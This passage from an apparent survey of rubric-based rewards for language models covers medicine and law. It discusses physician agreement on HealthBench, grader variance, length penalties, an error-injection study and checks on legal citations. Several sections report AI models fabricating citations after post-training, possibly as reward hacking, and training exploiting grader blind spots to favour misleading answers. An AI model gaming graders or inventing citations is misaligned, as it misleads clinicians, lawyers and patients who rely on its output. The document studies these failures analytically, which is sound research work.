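| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
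| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Length alone doesn't explain the damage, since halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the untrained model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Tripling the weights on critical criteria didn't help either, but this was a fairly mild change. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so if all the weights were similar to begin with, the ordinary criteria still carried more than half of the total weight.

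Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall rating of the same checklist did as well as ProRubric, which fits the earlier finding that implicit aggregation works best. Partial credit also worked, so the all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential. Under all the better rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. A designer with a medical checklist should probably try the overall rating first, because it needs no regrouping, and keep the separate verdicts for finding out what went wrong.

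In science, the overall rating and the unchanged groups recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. A weighted sum isn't always harmful. It raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and other writing, and it beat ProRubric on a benchmark of research questions, where broad coverage is the aim.

These results seem to conflict with Dixit and Hosseini's advice to split bundled criteria. A designer could follow both by having the judge mark each criterion separately, then using a scoring formula that requires several to be met together. The ProRubric experiments didn't test this, because their judge gave a single verdict on each group.

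None of these rewards recovered most of the lost appropriateness. The paper attributes this to groups still being able to make up for one another, as they do for answer C. But the version with a single group cannot have this problem, and its appropriateness was no higher. There must be another cause too, perhaps criteria missing from the rubrics, which is how earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues explains the same kind of decline.

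Imitation worked better than any of the rewards on these two measures. The researchers trained the same model to copy a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. But accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both coverage and appropriateness. Clinicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness but did not score any answers. On a test of agreement with physicians, where 1 would be perfect, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 and the average physician scored 0.65. On complex responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written ProRubric's groups, so it might favor answers from models trained on them, but using another model to write the groups changed appropriateness scores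 by less than two points.

The researchers also asked two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, to compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs it could decide and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric-trained model's answers to the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of pairs. Clinicians would need to read the answers to settle whether training with ProRubric improved them.

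## Medicine: how far physician-written rubrics can be trusted

Clinicians rarely read the answers in rubric experiments, so the scores can be trusted only if the judge model grades roughly as a physician would and the criteria cover the mistakes that harm patients. Tests of OpenAI's two medical benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, suggest that judge models grade about as well as a second physician, but that many dangerous mistakes don't change the score.

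### HealthBench and its model grader

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. The model under test writes the next reply. The 262 physicians who built the benchmark had practiced in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth −10 to 10 points, and the average conversation has about 11. A reply's score is the usual weighted sum.

Most of the criteria are specific to a single conversation and were written by physicians. The other 14% come from a list of 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across the benchmark. OpenAI applied a consensus criterion to a conversation only if most of the physicians consulted agreed it was relevant.

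The grader, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion separately as met or not met. OpenAI tested it by comparing its marks with physicians' marks on the same replies, using macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

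*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model it used as a grader. The model scored 0.698, while individual physicians scored 0.672 when compared with the others who had marked the same reply.

So a good judge model marks these criteria about as well as another physician would. But the test covered only the consensus criteria, so it provides no direct evidence about the criteria written for single conversations, which make up 86% of the benchmark.

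### When physicians disagree

A grader's agreement with a physician means less if physicians disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Disagreement was lowest for criteria about hedging, or expressing the right amount of uncertainty (19.2%), and highest for criteria about seeking context (30.0%), where the physician has to decide whether the reply should have asked for more information.

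When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them. Most cases had exactly two marks, so even a perfect grader could match at most about 89% of the marks and reach a macro F1 of at most about 0.86. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 largely to this ceiling. There is still a fair gap between 0.709 and 0.86, although the real ceiling is lower than 0.86 because some pairs of physicians must have agreed by luck.

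Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the study's marks, so few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, on how a particular physician reacted to it, or on chance. The data can't separate these, because no physician marked the same case twice.

Medical specialty didn't help to explain the disagreement, and neither did the wording of the criteria, except slightly. Missing information was the best lead. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

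| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| The medicine itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the question is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians can apparently agree on how to handle an open medical question, perhaps because they agree that the reply should say it is open. They disagree more when a question leaves out facts that they have to imagine. But the tags for these two kinds of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

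Adding the missing facts to each case could reduce disagreement, but the case would then no longer test whether the model asks for them, and asking is a large part of a consultation. It is probably better to leave the facts out and have physicians agree beforehand on which question the reply must ask.

Clinicians also find it hard to agree on safety. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used comparisons from a platform where clinicians choose between two answers to the same case. Agreement between clinicians on which answer was safer had a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.40 to 0.62 for qualities such as clinical soundness and fit with the setting. The judge model's agreement with clinicians about safety was just as low.

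A judge model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other can still be a worse source of rewards than a panel of physicians. Physicians' disagreements vary from case to case, so many would average out over a large training run. A single judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

### Changing the grader

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also showed how much a HealthBench score depends on the grader. All the scores below belong to the same model, gpt-oss-120b, at its low reasoning setting:

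| Grader | Full HealthBench | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's run, so GPT-4.1 graded a different set of answers from the other two graders. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because gpt-oss-120b scored only 57.6 in OpenAI's run at its high reasoning setting. The other two graders marked identical answers and still gave scores 9.4 points apart.

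There is no simple correction for the difference between graders, because Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the consensus criteria. The comparison with physicians is also limited. The two graders match physicians almost equally well on the consensus criteria, but their overall scores differ by about seven points, mostly because of criteria that have no physicians' marks to compare.

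Scores are therefore comparable only when the same grader produced them. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, used GPT-5-mini to grade current models on the hard subset. With reasoning on, NAVER's own 31-billion-parameter model scored 51.48, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.26 and GPT-5.6-sol at 36.14. These scores can't be meaningfully compared with those in the table. The ranking can also change between benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, with the same grader, Claude Opus 5 led by 10 points.

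### HealthBench Professional and the penalty for length

HealthBench Professional is smaller and aimed at clinicians. Its 525 conversations come from 190 physicians who were testing a chat assistant for their own work, including consultations about patients, medical writing and searches for evidence. In about a third of the conversations, the physician was trying to make the assistant fail. The rubrics average just over two criteria per conversation, and GPT-5.4 grades the responses against them.

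Longer replies tend to meet more criteria. A physician with a patient waiting may prefer a short reply, but under an ordinary rubric a long one loses nothing for burying the useful sentence. OpenAI therefore added a length adjustment to the score. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models, gives the rate from OpenAI's paper as 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ per character beyond 2,000:

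adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (number of characters − 2,000)

The length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters over the limit of roughly 300 words. In OpenAI's published code, replies under the limit gain points at the same rate.

Adjusting for length can change whether training appears to have improved a model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues adjusted HealthBench scores from before and after they trained several models on medical answers. Apertus-70B's average answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and its raw score rose from 39.4 to 49.3. Its adjusted score rose only from 35.7 to 40.3, so more than half of the gain came from length. Gemma-3-27B's raw score rose by 0.8 points, but its adjusted score fell by 1.4.

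The length penalty is small compared with the value of a criterion. In a rubric with two equally weighted criteria, each is worth 50 points, so adding 500 characters raises the expected score if they have more than a 3% chance of meeting a criterion the reply would otherwise miss. Training on the adjusted score would therefore still reward a model for adding another paragraph that might meet one.

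Developers can also tune the length of replies directly. *MDIA* set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. By the formula, that reduction alone adds 4.7 points if the replies still meet the same criteria. Cutting further would have been a mistake, because replies under 2,000 characters left out things the criteria required and had the lowest rubric scores.

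*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar length adjustment, but starts from the median length of ten models' answers, which was 1,151 characters for its standardized cases. It also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, and being short can't raise that score. HealthBench has no such rule, so a dangerous error lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

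### The error-injection study

If a rubric score reflects safety, adding a dangerous mistake to a good answer should lower the score. Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), using 500 HealthBench questions, nearly all of HealthBench Professional, and a sample from LiveMedBench, a regularly updated benchmark built from real clinical cases found online.

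OpenAI's o3 model answered each question. Two other models decided which of 13 types of error could plausibly occur in the answer, and only the types they agreed on were kept. Another model, without using the rubric, rewrote the answer to include one such error and left the rest alone. A program checked that the edit was small. A judge model checked that the error was the intended one, that it could affect the patient's care and that the text still read naturally. Finally, the benchmark's usual grader scored the original and altered answers separately.

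One pair answered a question about a child's ear infection. The original answer suggested a pain reliever such as acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and the altered answer suggested one such as aspirin, which can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked whether the errors mattered. Two of them independently reviewed each of 117 HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of the reviews they found that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Reviewers of the same pair agreed 69.2% of the time.

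Most of the errors had no effect on the score:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

If ties count as half a win, the original won 60% of the time on HealthBench and 52% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 50% expected by chance.

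The reviewers disagreed most about four types of error: invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and needless referrals to emergency care. Leaving out all four barely changes the result on HealthBench, where about 57% of the remaining pairs still tie. This suggests that the ties aren't simply due to errors too minor to deserve a lower score.

Grader noise probably explains some of the pairs in which the altered answer won. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench answers again on another day, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs, although the overall percentages stayed about the same.

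HealthBench Professional has many ties partly because its rubrics are short, which gives an error fewer chances to affect the score. Adding criteria alone doesn't solve this, because HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but the extra score differences favored the altered answer almost as often as the original.

These errors are artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to catch. The original answers may also contain mistakes, since nobody verified them. The design still suits the question because the two answers are nearly identical and any difference in quality comes from a known mistake.

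### Which errors lower the score

The results varied greatly by type of error. The table gives the HealthBench figures. "Could change care" is the share of the 18 clinical reviews for each error type in which the answer was yes. The last column is the share of altered answers for which no criterion written for that question was about the altered content.

| Error | Example | Could change care | Score fell | Score unchanged | No relevant criterion |
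|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Telling someone with chest pain to wait | 100% | 73% | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | Surgery that the evidence doesn't support | 94% | 61% | 34% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Isotretinoin during pregnancy | 94% | 57% | 39% | 47% |
| Over-triage | Emergency care for a tension headache | 72% | 47% | 42% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaving out a safety instruction | 94% | 34% | 56% | 35% |
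| Wrong diagnosis | Blaming stomach pain on diabetes | 78% | 31% | 56% | 41% |
| Overgeneralization | Applying a result from severe cases to everyone | 67% | 20% | 70% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache | 100% | 20% | 69% | 72% |
| Extra diagnosis | Adding possible lung disease to pneumonia | 72% | 19% | 67% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | Citing a study that doesn't exist | 50% | 19% | 66% | 95% |
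| Overconfidence | "Definitely cancer" on weak evidence | 67% | 18% | 73% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | A wrong cutoff for starting treatment | 100% | 16% | 72% | 88% |

The remaining type, failing to ask for information, occurred in only six HealthBench pairs, too few to interpret.

Physician-written rubrics work best on advice that a physician can foresee. Anyone writing criteria for a question about chest pain will include calling an ambulance, so an answer that tells the patient to wait usually loses points. So does an answer that recommends an obviously wrong treatment or a drug the patient must not take.

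Doses and thresholds are much harder for a rubric to cover. An answer may mention five drugs, and the physician writing the rubric doesn't know in advance which five. Every reviewer considered the dose and threshold errors serious enough to change care, yet about 70% of those errors left the score unchanged.

Farrow and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main limit, but their data suggest it isn't the only one. Even the criteria that concerned the altered content favored the original only about 61% of the time, again counting ties as half. This may be partly because, for a dose error, the study counted any criterion that referred to the drug as relevant. A criterion can catch a wrong dose only if it specifies the correct one, and one that only requires the answer to recommend acetaminophen is met at any dose.

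The rubrics also often failed to penalize unsupported diagnoses. Adding one can send a patient for needless tests, but it lowered the score in only 19% of pairs and raised it in 14%. Most criteria give points for including something, so an addition rarely lowers the score unless the physician wrote a penalty for it. Training a model on such a rubric therefore does little to discourage doubtful diagnoses.

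Errors were also harder to catch in longer answers. Farrow and colleagues used a different model to insert errors into answers from o3 and from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. The score fell in 31% of the o3 pairs and 47% of the OpenBioLLM-70B pairs. The typical o3 answer was more than twice as long, and length explained roughly 40% of the gap. Since rubric training often makes answers longer, a rubric could become less sensitive to errors as training goes on.

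Changing the grader helps somewhat. On the same o3 pairs, the altered answer scored lower in 31% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 40% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% with GLM 5.2. But GLM 5.2 scored the altered answer higher in 17% of pairs, nearly twice as often as the others. All three graders agreed on the outcome for only 38% of pairs. They agreed on 88–91% of the marks for question-specific criteria, but on only 71–82% for the consensus criteria, which depend more on the grader's own medical knowledge.

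An earlier experiment in the same study supports writing facts into the criteria. The researchers took 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers from an existing dataset and graded them with generic, moderately specific and very specific rubrics. The choice of grader mattered less as the rubrics became more specific. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

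### Targeted criteria and looking things up

The researchers knew which errors they had inserted, so they could test whether criteria aimed at those errors would find them. They wrote one criterion for each type of error, worth −7 points, and graded the HealthBench answers again. With the matching criterion, the grader caught 86% of the needless emergency referrals and 62% of the wrong treatments. It caught only 31% of the wrong doses, 17% of the wrong thresholds and 2% of the omissions. A criterion that describes dose errors in general doesn't state the right dose, so the grader still has to supply it.

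The criterion for invented evidence seemed to do best, at 91%. To check this, the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024. The grader called 29 of them invented, sometimes on the grounds that their dates were in the future. It also called 8 of 10 real studies published before 2024 invented. A model trained with this criterion would probably learn to stop citing research, real or invented.

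The criterion for failing to ask for information was unusable because about 45% of the unaltered answers also triggered it. Physicians disagree most in this area.

Searching for evidence worked better on doses. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs in which the rubric had given both answers the same score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, then searched the web for each one and judged whether the results supported it. In 88.7% of the pairs, the inserted error appeared among the claims, and the system flagged 87.5% of those errors as unsupported. Overall, it found about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. When a dose error appeared among the claims, the system flagged it 94% of the time.

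The check also flagged the original text in 55.3% of the pairs. Some of those flags may point to real mistakes, but using the check as a training penalty would punish many sound statements. It is more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should read. A more thorough system, which split each answer into about 170 claims, was too expensive for the researchers to run.

Checking doses may not require a web search. A program could extract each drug and dose from an answer and compare them with the limits in a drug reference. It would miss subtler mistakes, such as a normal dose given to a patient with failing kidneys, but it should catch a hundredfold overdose like the one in Farrow and colleagues' opening example. The study didn't test this, but giving a program the parts it can check is the usual remedy for a mixed task.

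### From a good answer to a better outcome

Even a rubric that caught every error would measure only the quality of a text, and a patient's health depends on more than that. Benchmark results also show that a model's replies can improve without its diagnoses improving. NAVER's training raised its model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 23.80 to 51.48, but accuracy on published clinical cases barely changed, from 78.02% to 77.86%.

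HealthBench also fixes the conversation in advance and grades only the next reply, so it doesn't measure what the patient does with that reply. In 2025, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

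On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. They chose the right level of care in less than 44.2% of cases, against 56.3% for the models alone. Participants often left out important details, and often didn't choose the right condition even when the model mentioned it. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

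The participants weren't actually ill, and the models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for the missing details, but a stronger model won't necessarily help a user who ignores the important sentence in its response. The response earns full marks on a rubric for that sentence whether or not the user acts on it.

Results look better when the user is a clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and a network of clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But the study found no statistically significant difference in how many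 patients later said they felt better.

Few developers can run a study of that size, but the experiment by Bean and colleagues is cheap enough to imitate. The developer of a tool for patients can show the tool's replies to a few hundred people, ask what they would do next, and compare their choices with a physician's.

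## Law: what can be checked and what lawyers must judge

Legal writing is easier to check than medical advice in one respect, because it cites its sources. A memo usually names a statute or a court decision for each important claim, and a program can look most of them up. But the lookup doesn't show whether a decision supports the claim, and judge models are still unreliable at checking this. The advice itself is even harder to check, because good lawyers may disagree about it.

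### Contracts, tax statutes and holdings

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks, most of which give the model a text to analyze, such as a contract. An early version, *LegalBench* (2022), organized the tasks around IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), a standard scheme for legal analysis. An answer key works best when a question tests one of these steps and supplies the others.

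Finding a contract clause needs a careful scoring rule, even though it seems the simplest legal task to check. Suppose the termination clause takes up 80 words of an 8,000-word contract. A checker that tests only whether the answer contains the clause gives full marks to a model that returns the entire contract. An F1 score computed on words also accounts for the extra text, so the entire contract scores only 0.02. But an answer that omits a ten-word exception from the clause still scores 0.93, even though the client's right to terminate may depend on that exception. The answer key should therefore mark such words as required.

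A tax question has one correct number as its answer if the facts leave no room for interpretation. Suppose a statute taxes income above $12,000 at 10%, and raises the threshold by $3,000 for anyone who supports a parent. A taxpayer who earns $40,000 and supports her mother owes 10% of $25,000, or $2,500. If the question says only that she pays her mother's rent, the answer depends on whether paying rent counts as support. The answer key then reflects the question writer's opinion on a point that a court might decide differently.

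*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a more ambitious reward. A model translates legal rules into formal code, and GRPO reinforces the translations that pass a test suite. The tests come from legal commentary and worked examples, so they reflect the commentators' reading of the law and cover only the situations the commentators discussed.

A holding is the part of a court's opinion that decides a legal question. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right holding when given only a case's citation, without the passage that relied on it. The strongest models did so about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. They had learned much of the case law in training, so rewarding this task may do little to teach a model to read an opinion.

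### Checking a citation

Invented cases have become a common problem in court. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-hallucinated material in filings. It had an estimated 712 entries in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill. The database distinguishes invented cases, false quotations or misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that a later court has overturned, as Pfefferkorn explains. A grader can check for these in the same order:

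| Check | What a program can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the name, volume and page | Cases missing from the database |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Search the opinion for the words, allowing for marked omissions | Whether the court was only describing a party's argument |
| Does the case support the claim, and is it still good law? | Look up whether a later court has overruled it | Whether the holding fits the claim, and which points the later court overruled |

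A 2026 court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A program can do most of this checking. *GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, uses a program to confirm that citations are well formed and lead to a source, then has a model audit whether the source supports each assertion. The paper compares 148 of the model's verdicts with those of two law-trained annotators, and treats the audit as a reliable warning but its label for the type of fault as only advisory.

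Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hallucination-Free?* how often legal research tools can be wrong even when the cases they cite are real. They put 202 questions to commercial tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it said something false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. A separate grader agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample (kappa 0.77).

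Many of the published errors would pass the first two checks. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision as good law while citing the case that had overruled it.

Newer tools seem to do better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested four AI products on about 200 legal research questions in July 2025. The products scored 74–78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Vals AI had used automatic grading in its first legal study, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. For the legal research study, it had lawyers and law librarians grade the answers blind, because what counts as correct can vary.

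These results should be read with some caution. Vendors could withdraw before publication, as LexisNexis had done in the first study, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The lawyers lost some points because their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer, though a client might not have missed those parts.

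### Judge models and the third check

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether judge models can tell that a real case doesn't support a claim. Each judge read a passage from a court opinion or a brief, along with the material it cited. Verma had spoiled some of the citations by substituting another case or changing only the page number. The 14 model setups caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. The table shows four of the judges on court opinions:

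| Judge | Wrong pages accepted (false positives) | Valid citations rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.9% |

When told to check the exact page, the automatic graders caught 10–28 percentage points more of the citations to wrong pages in court opinions, but they also rejected more valid citations.

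These figures show that judges often accept a page that is merely on the right topic. They don't show how often a judge would accept a seriously misleading citation, because a wrong page number is often a harmless slip. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined, the model attributed to the page an express statement that it didn't contain. In 92% of GPT-5's errors on passages containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page. A text search would have caught these errors, so it makes sense to check quotations first.

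The records used to check whether a case is still good law have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied the effect of such gaps using internet standards, which replace one another much as statutes do. Judge models received an answer that cited a replaced standard, plus the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new ones. With this information alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it also received an incomplete record that listed the old standards as in force, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

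A designer can avoid this by running the lookup and the judge separately and having a lawyer examine any citation that either flags. Court decisions will probably be harder to check than standards, because a later court can overrule one point and leave the rest in force.

Graders that reward citations should also check them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open-weight models on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training (the stages after the initial training on text) and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models. A preference model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. Naboulsi didn't change any model's training reward, so the study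 can't show that rewards caused the fabrication.

If a grader penalizes bad citations but not missing ones, a model could learn to rely on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because the software hides citations that carry a warning flag. The grader should therefore also require an authority for each important legal claim.

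### PRBench: rubrics for law and finance

Grading open-ended legal advice requires a rubric, and the largest public set of rubrics is Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). A group of 182 legal and finance professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks, based on their own work or their clients' questions. The legal contributors all had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. The questions cover 114 countries and territories, and about 30% follow an earlier exchange with a chatbot.

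| | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 | 500 |
| Criteria | 10,264 | 9,092 |
| Median criteria per task | 16 | 17 |
| Questions from expert users | 74% | 53% |
| Best score, all tasks | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tasks in the hard subset | 300 | 250 |
| Best score, hard subset | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the score is the usual weighted sum. The legal criteria include accuracy, application of the law to the facts, and procedure. The finance criteria also reward showing the work so that another professional can reproduce it.

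A second expert reviewed each task while its author was writing it. Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, though reviewers can easily overlook missing ones. The published finance example also combines four separate steps for handling a cash shortage into one 10-point criterion, although the instructions ruled out combining steps this way.

To choose a judge model, the researchers had pairs of experts mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Average agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.59 between the experts. GPT-4.1 did equally well, but o4-mini was cheaper, so they chose it. As with HealthBench, the judge marks answers against a given list of criteria about as well as another professional would.

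The scores come from a November 2025 comparison of 20 models, so current models probably do better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro scored highest. Models were better at following instructions and giving practical help than at accuracy or showing their work. Web search had mixed effects. On the hard legal tasks, it raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. The researchers think some models relied on their sources instead of giving a coherent answer.

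### Why a good lawyer might reject the rubric

The published legal example shows how hard it is to write a rubric that every competent lawyer would accept. In it, a New Hampshire police officer searches a man's house without a warrant. The man films the officer from his driveway without telling him, and prosecutors charge the man with felony wiretapping because the video has sound. His lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy.

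At least four of the criteria reward versions of the same argument, that the officer had no reasonable expectation of privacy. An answer built around a different defense starts at a large disadvantage. The rubric also treats any mention of other defenses or pretrial motions, such as a motion to suppress evidence, as critically detrimental. Its author may have wanted to keep the answer focused, but another defense lawyer might think it careless to leave them out.

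When lawyers disagree like this, a designer can drop the disputed criterion or reward answers that give the reasons on both sides. The designer would find more disagreements by having a second lawyer write a rubric without seeing the first one than by asking that lawyer to approve a finished list.

The right strategy also depends on the client. One client may want the charge dropped quietly, while another wants to establish a right and sue for damages. The rubric gives only 3 points for suggesting that the lawyer approach the prosecutor before filing a motion, which could be the best advice for the first client. The prompt needs to state the client's aims, because otherwise the grader rewards answers that fit the rubric writer's guess about them.

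Jurisdiction causes errors in both answers and grading. In the Vals AI study, scores were 14 points lower on the few questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, but the lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and applied the right law. A grader that relied on the jurisdiction named in the question would have marked them wrong. Graders must also account for which courts bind which others. Westlaw's tool once described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which is impossible.

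Including a date in the question helps keep any answer key accurate, but a legal question may need two dates. A new statute often doesn't apply to earlier events, so the right answer can depend on both when the client signed the contract and when the lawyer gives the advice.

### A misleading memo with full marks

The New Hampshire rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals court decision upholding the right to film police in public. A hypothetical memo meets every positive criterion and triggers no penalty. It cites *Glik* correctly and quotes it accurately, but then adds that *Glik* also protects people who record the police in secret.

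Simon Glik had filmed openly, and the court didn't decide whether the First Amendment protects secret recording. This matters because the client never told the officer about the recording. The same court extended the right to secret recording in a later case, so the memo's conclusion may still be correct. But if the lawyer copies the sentence into a motion, the prosecutor can point out that the cited case doesn't support it, and the judge may start to doubt the rest of the motion.

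The memo scores 1.0. *Glik* exists, the quotation is accurate and the case is still good law. A judge model that checks for a matching topic will probably accept the citation, since the case is about recording the police. No criterion covers what the court in *Glik* said about secrecy.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a GRPO group contains four copies of this misleading memo and four accurate memos that leave out only the suggestion about approaching the prosecutor. The accurate memos score 3 points lower, about 2% of the total. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so every misleading memo gets an advantage of +1 and every accurate one gets −1.

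Giving zero to any memo with a citation that a judge model rejects could penalize many memos whose citations are all valid. GPT-5.4 with reasoning rejected 13.1% of valid citations in court opinions. At that rate, and if its mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one citation in 75% of memos with ten valid citations. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would be 34%, but it accepted nearly two-thirds of citations to the wrong page.

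It is probably better to give a reward of zero only for failures that a program can establish, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, and to subtract less when a judge model finds that a case may not support the claim. Adding a second model can make those judgments more reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* found that accepting an answer only when a cheap second model agreed halved the wrong citations and kept nearly all the correct answers. Lawyers should still read a sample of the citations that both models accept.

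### Court rulings as rewards

An automatic grader can use court records to score one narrow task, predicting how a case will end, because a judgment usually shows who won. Even for this task the records are flawed, because many disputes settle and never produce a ruling. Settlement is easier when both sides can see who would win, so the cases that reach judgment aren't typical of those a lawyer advises on.

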